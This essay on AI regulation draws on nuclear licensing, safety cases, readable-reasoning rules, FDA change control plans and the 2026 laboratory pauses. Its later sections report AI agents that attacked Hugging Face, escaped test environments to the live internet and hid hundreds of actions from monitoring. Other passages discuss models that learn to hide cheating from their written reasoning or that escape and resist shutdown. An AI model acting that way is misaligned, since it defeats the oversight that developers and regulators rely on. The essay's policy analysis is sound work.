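American nuclear regulation shows how rules can disadvantage unfamiliar designs when officials know one kind of technology very well. Nearly all commercial reactors in the United States are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, and the main licensing rules were developed around them. One rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during an accident. Some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the coolant and have no such tubes. Their developers have to obtain exemptions from such rules or propose substitutes, and they have far less operating experience to support their arguments.

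In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write "technology-inclusive" rules by the end of 2027. The commission published its proposal, known as Part 53, in October 2024. The proposal would rely more on limits that suit any reactor, such as how much radiation people nearby could receive, and let applicants show how their designs meet them. Writing rules this way was slow, and critics complained that an early draft of well over a thousand pages was no easier to use than the old rules.

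The older rules made it harder, but not impossible, to license reactors that weren't cooled by water. In December 2023 the commission approved construction of Kairos Power's Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt. It was the first reactor not cooled by water to get such approval in over 50 years. The rules don't fully explain that gap. The American navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, manufacturers built on that experience, and orders for all kinds of reactors later collapsed for economic reasons. Licensing probably strengthened a lead that light-water reactors already had.

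AI regulators could repeat this pattern if they wrote their first detailed rules around transformers. The remedy would be harder to copy. Every reactor's worst accidents involve radiation, which engineers can measure in the same units whatever the design, but no single unit covers AI harms as different as fraud, a stolen pathogen recipe and loss of control. Physicists can also predict much of how a new reactor will behave before anyone builds it, which AI developers can't yet do for a new model.

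### The burden of proof

A safety case is meant to avoid the need for detailed rules for each design. The developer makes a claim, such as that a system won't help an amateur produce a nerve agent, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that the system lacks the knowledge, that it refuses to share what it does know, and that nobody can copy its weights and remove the refusals. A reviewer then looks for gaps. Another developer could support the same main claim with a different argument.

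In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Checking during training has a clear advantage over checking before release, because a sufficiently capable model might deceive its developers or escape before its planned release. But the developer would have to argue about abilities the model hasn't yet acquired. This would be easiest for a slightly larger version of an existing model, because the earlier versions give some idea of what to expect. The requirement would therefore be easier to meet for OpenAI and its main competitors, which already have such models, than for a newcomer with an unusual architecture.

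Scher and Thiergart say that ideal international coordination might depend on approved safety cases. They use compute limits as a proxy because researchers understand AI safety too poorly to specify those cases. They add that countries would have to monitor every running copy of a model to confirm that its developer was following the safety case. One way to do this is to keep the weights inside a secure data centre, which would be awkward for a robot that has to work without a connection and impossible for a model that anyone can download.

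Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it bars any design that nobody can convincingly argue is safe. This rightly excludes dangerous systems, but it also excludes systems with too little evidence to judge. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 200 chance of a serious failure per run. A familiar system has passed 1,500 independent trials without one, which gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 500. An unfamiliar system has passed all 150 of its trials, which is only enough to show that its rate is below 1 in 50. The regulator approves the familiar system and rejects the unfamiliar one, but the familiar system could still be the more dangerous of the two, for example if it fails once in 2,000 runs and the other never fails.

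Reversing the burden would be worse for catastrophic risks, since officials would have to prove that a system was dangerous before they could stop it. A better answer is to make evidence easier to obtain. Governments could let developers test new designs at a small scale under close supervision, much as Hermes will test a new kind of reactor before anyone builds a full-sized one. They could also pay for trials of designs that have no rich sponsor. Small-scale testing works less well if dangerous abilities appear only at a large scale, because it could not fully support the argument that the first large version of a new architecture is safe.

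### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of deception or forbidden plans. This reasoning would also be useful evidence in a safety case, so a government might require developers to keep it readable. That requirement sounds like a neutral rule about results.

In practice it would favour models that think in words, and developers have a commercial reason to build other kinds. Pangu chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of 153,376, so one piece carries at most about 17 bits of information. Inside the model, the same step is a list of 5,120 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold about 82,000 bits. A model that fed these numbers back into itself without first turning them into words could pass on much more information from one step to the next. Nobody knows in advance how much of that capacity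 would be useful, but if even a small part were, such a model might reason better or more cheaply.

Readable and unreadable AI also differ by degree. V3 has 61 layers and performs many calculations in each before it produces a piece of text, and people can't read those calculations either. A rule would have to limit how much a system may compute between readable steps. Systems that loop for a long time without producing words would exceed that limit, while ordinary transformers would comply unchanged. The limit would also discourage some kinds of recurrent processing, which people worried about AI welfare might welcome.

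Lawmakers could require only that inspectors be able to find out why a system acted, without mentioning words or loops. A developer might then build a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into English. But inspectors would need to know that the translation was accurate. Until someone could show this, they would probably accept only written reasoning, which would leave the same designs on the market.

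A model's written reasoning can also mislead. If developers punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. A rule that required only readable reasoning would allow fluent text that had little to do with the model's actual computation. To prevent this, regulators would also have to forbid, or at least limit, training that rewards reasoning for looking good, which would mean regulating how developers train their models.

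How much the requirement reduces variety depends on which systems it covers. A tumour detector does not reason in words and has little need to, since doctors can compare its results with biopsies. But when an agent plans for weeks and can spend a company's money, its reasoning may contain the only early warning of what it will do. Limiting the requirement to such agents would still exclude architectures that reason in numbers from some of the most valuable work, at least until their developers found another way to show what those systems were planning.

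## When must the limits be set?

A law requiring AI to reason in readable text would cause little disruption today, because many leading models still write out their reasoning. The same law passed in ten years might outlaw an industry's main product, but by then officials would know whether unreadable reasoning was dangerous. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know which harms to prevent. Collingridge recounts that in the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people know the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

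The dilemma is worse for a technology that changes faster than the law. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first duties for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027.

Collingridge advised preferring choices whose mistakes are easy to detect and correct. Governments could follow this advice by preparing to regulate AI later, by keeping the physical means of restraining it, or by agreeing in advance how limits will change.

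### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI could do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that takes years. The "radical" part is that governments would pay for almost any useful preparation, even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, provided it didn't slow innovation.

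Critics of early rules argue that legislators predict technology badly. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind R1, its leading reasoning system.

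Winter and Bullock propose these measures:

- Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to a government office. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- Auditors would check whether those policies were adequate and whether companies followed them.
- The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company had broken no law.
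- Companies could share safety information without breaching competition law, and governments could share it with close allies.
- Agencies, rather than legislatures, would define which models the rules cover. Some rules would take effect only after a specified event.
- Governments would test models themselves and subsidise independent testers.
- Official security standards would help companies protect their weights and research secrets from theft.
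- Governments would pay experts more and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.
- Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill.

These measures do not favour a particular design, but they stop a dangerous development only when somebody uses the new powers. Winter and Bullock also accept that officials might use these powers too soon, or to keep themselves in office. They therefore leave out broader emergency powers and suggest that governments use only AI that follows the law.

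The strategy depends on recognising when preparation is no longer enough. Winter and Bullock say that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't define a test for either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that became public between July and September 2026. Officials might disagree about whether these are the signal to regulate or the result of badly configured tests that engineers can fix. Unless governments agree on a trigger beforehand, they could keep preparing indefinitely.

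### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still restrain AI once they decide to. Like the draft treaty, it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes 15 developments that could make the kind of control in the treaty much harder or impossible.

| Development | Effect on control | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
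| AI chips spread to unknown places | Smugglers, stockpiling governments or military sites could hide enough for a large training run | With difficulty |
| Many more factories make AI chips | Officials can't track new chips from a few sources | With difficulty |
| Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Inspectors may have to insist on switching chips off | Yes |
| Developers train across many small sites | Each site is too small for inspectors to monitor | With difficulty |
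| Training becomes more efficient | The compute needed for a given ability falls by 3 to 60 times a year | Almost impossible |
| New methods or longer reasoning raise ability | Training compute becomes a poor guide to danger | Almost impossible |
| Research restrictions fail | Researchers move to uncooperative countries, or AI does the research | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
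| That model's weights become public | Anyone with a few suitable chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| An autonomous model escapes | It may copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and investors have more to lose from restraint | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against limits, perhaps using persuasive AI | Yes |
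| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals won't trust one another to hold back | Yes |
| Countries won't punish violations | Cheating becomes worthwhile | Yes |
| World politics changes | More countries build advanced AI, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

Many of these developments would reinforce one another. Hidden chips, for instance, become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved sixtyfold each year instead of threefold, training at the draft treaty's upper limit would escape monitoring in less than 14 months rather than four years. Governments therefore can't tell from these estimates whether they have months or years to set up monitoring.

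The difficulty of enforcing limits would increase most when somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another that could. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, so officials would have to watch far more places to control its use. A country that deleted every copy of the model could still be unable to prove it to a rival, because developers routinely save many copies during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

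*The Closing Window* acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and it recommends acting early for that reason. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't give governments a date by which limits must be set. The paper's ratings of reversibility are also judgements rather than measurements.

The argument applies mainly to limits on building AI. Even if chips spread everywhere, a pharmacy could still demand independent evidence before filling an AI system's prescription, and a court could award damages. Governments could therefore introduce these limits much later than a ban on training, although the limits wouldn't stop a criminal who ran a stolen model outside such institutions.

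### Which preparations should come first?

*Radical Optionality* and *The Closing Window* agree on more than their conclusions suggest:

| Measure | *Radical Optionality* | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | Listed as a further option |
| Government tracking of AI abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing information abroad | With close allies | Especially between the United States and China |
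| Research on monitoring chips | Not discussed | Yes |
| Tracking chips and limiting direct sales to small buyers | Not discussed | Yes |
| Keeping chip production in few hands | Not discussed | Yes |
| A treaty banning frontier development | Rejected as bad policy and politically unrealistic | Should remain possible |

Winter and Bullock could easily accept research on chip monitoring, because taxpayers would pay for it. They would find limits on chip sales harder to accept, because a university or start-up that wanted its own chips might have to rent computing power from a large company instead.

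A simple calculation shows what divides the two positions. Suppose a line of research has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1,000 billion. A ban today would certainly prevent the disaster but would lose $60 billion in benefits. The government could instead wait until it knew whether the research was dangerous. If a late ban had only a 30% chance of working, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000, or $70 billion. If the government spent $10 billion on preparation and raised that chance to 80%, the expected loss, including that spending, would fall to 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or $30 billion. Preparing would be better than either banning the research now or waiting without preparation.

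But if the disaster cost ten times as much, preparing would cost $210 billion on average, and the immediate ban would be cheapest. So people who fear extinction have reason to reject even a well-prepared delay, while those who expect smaller harms have reason to prefer it.

A late ban also requires a skilled agency and a way to track and control the technology, both prepared in advance. Even a skilled agency can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a register of chips is of little use if the agency's staff can't interpret it. Governments could start with developments they can't reverse, such as by requiring outside testing before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model. They can wait longer on rules such as labels for chatbots, because a legislature can correct a bad labeling rule later.

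### Approving changes in advance

The United States already lets companies get some future changes approved in advance by a regulator. The maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly. That requirement suits a hip implant better than software that can improve with every new batch of data, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. For AI, the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

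Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung cancers on scans. The approved version finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. The plan lets the company retrain the software and adapt it to two more brands of scanner, as long as each new version does at least as well on both measures.

| Proposed change | Cancers found | Healthy patients flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
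| Retrain on new scans | 93% | 9% | The company may release it |
| Retrain to find smaller tumours | 95% | 14% | The company must keep the previous version |
| Adapt to one of the two scanner brands | 91% | 10% | The company may release it |
| Recommend treatments | Not tested | Not tested | The company needs a new approval |

The standard has to stay fixed. If the plan instead let the cancer detection rate fall by one percentage point with each update, ten updates could lower it from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule.

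A plan can cover updates that software makes automatically, so it doesn't rule out devices that keep learning. But the FDA expects the plan to describe changes specific enough to test, so a company that replaced the whole architecture would probably have to apply again. The first approval therefore gives the original design an advantage.

The method depends on a defined use and a measurable result, and a general-purpose model has neither. Its developer can't list abilities that nobody expects, and no test measures the risk of losing control as directly as testing software on a set of scans measures how many cancers it misses. Regulators could still use such plans for an agent's permissions. For example, a bank's agent might start with a payment limit of $1,000, which would rise to $10,000 after recipients had independently confirmed 5,000 payments. The plan would limit how the agent gained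 power without specifying how it reasoned.

### Conditional promises

AI companies have also made commitments that take effect only if a specified condition is met. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. Such a promise lets a company choose its response before competition makes the choice harder. The company gives up little until the condition is met, but keeping the promise then requires a large sacrifice.

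In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasonably worried that pausing alone could let a less careful rival get ahead. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that depends on a large lead may never apply. The cancer-software company, by contrast, can't rewrite its plan without the FDA's agreement.

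InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold, and the limits could change as safety methods improved. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

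Altman and Brockman want the standards to cover different technical approaches, but perplexity, the measure they prefer, doesn't suit all of them. They would base the thresholds on it and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A robot controller that doesn't predict text has no perplexity score. Even for language models, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits.

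### The pauses of 2026

The companies' recent pauses are the best evidence so far on whether AI development can stop once it is under way. On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to coordinating it. The actual pauses have been narrower:

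| Company and period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests in which agents tried to escape |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) of its next model | Smaller research projects and product releases |

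OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold in mid-August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment" first. OpenAI says its tighter security has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

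The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had agents attack its defences, and that they found unknown software flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these faults before it resumed training, so even a short stop can uncover dangers that a company missed during normal work. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

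Anthropic says its delay was a precaution and didn't follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Anthropic will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

The delay may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives, because the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of different measures. These estimates are medians from wide ranges.

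| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants Congress to require the longer one. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By comparison, in Lifland's model the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

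Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has paused. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in documents for its stock market listing. The blogger believes there was some delay, because false statements in such documents carry legal risks. But Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% the day Amodei's second essay appeared. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

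Amodei's proposed legislation would make pauses easier to check. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new frontier training run and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Lifland supports both ideas but thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race.

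The pauses show that a company can stop particular training runs on computers it controls, even with competitors close behind. Each company acted alone and planned to resume, so the pauses aren't evidence that the whole industry can stop. If its repairs worked, OpenAI could restart safely because the models were still on its own computers. It couldn't have paused a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.
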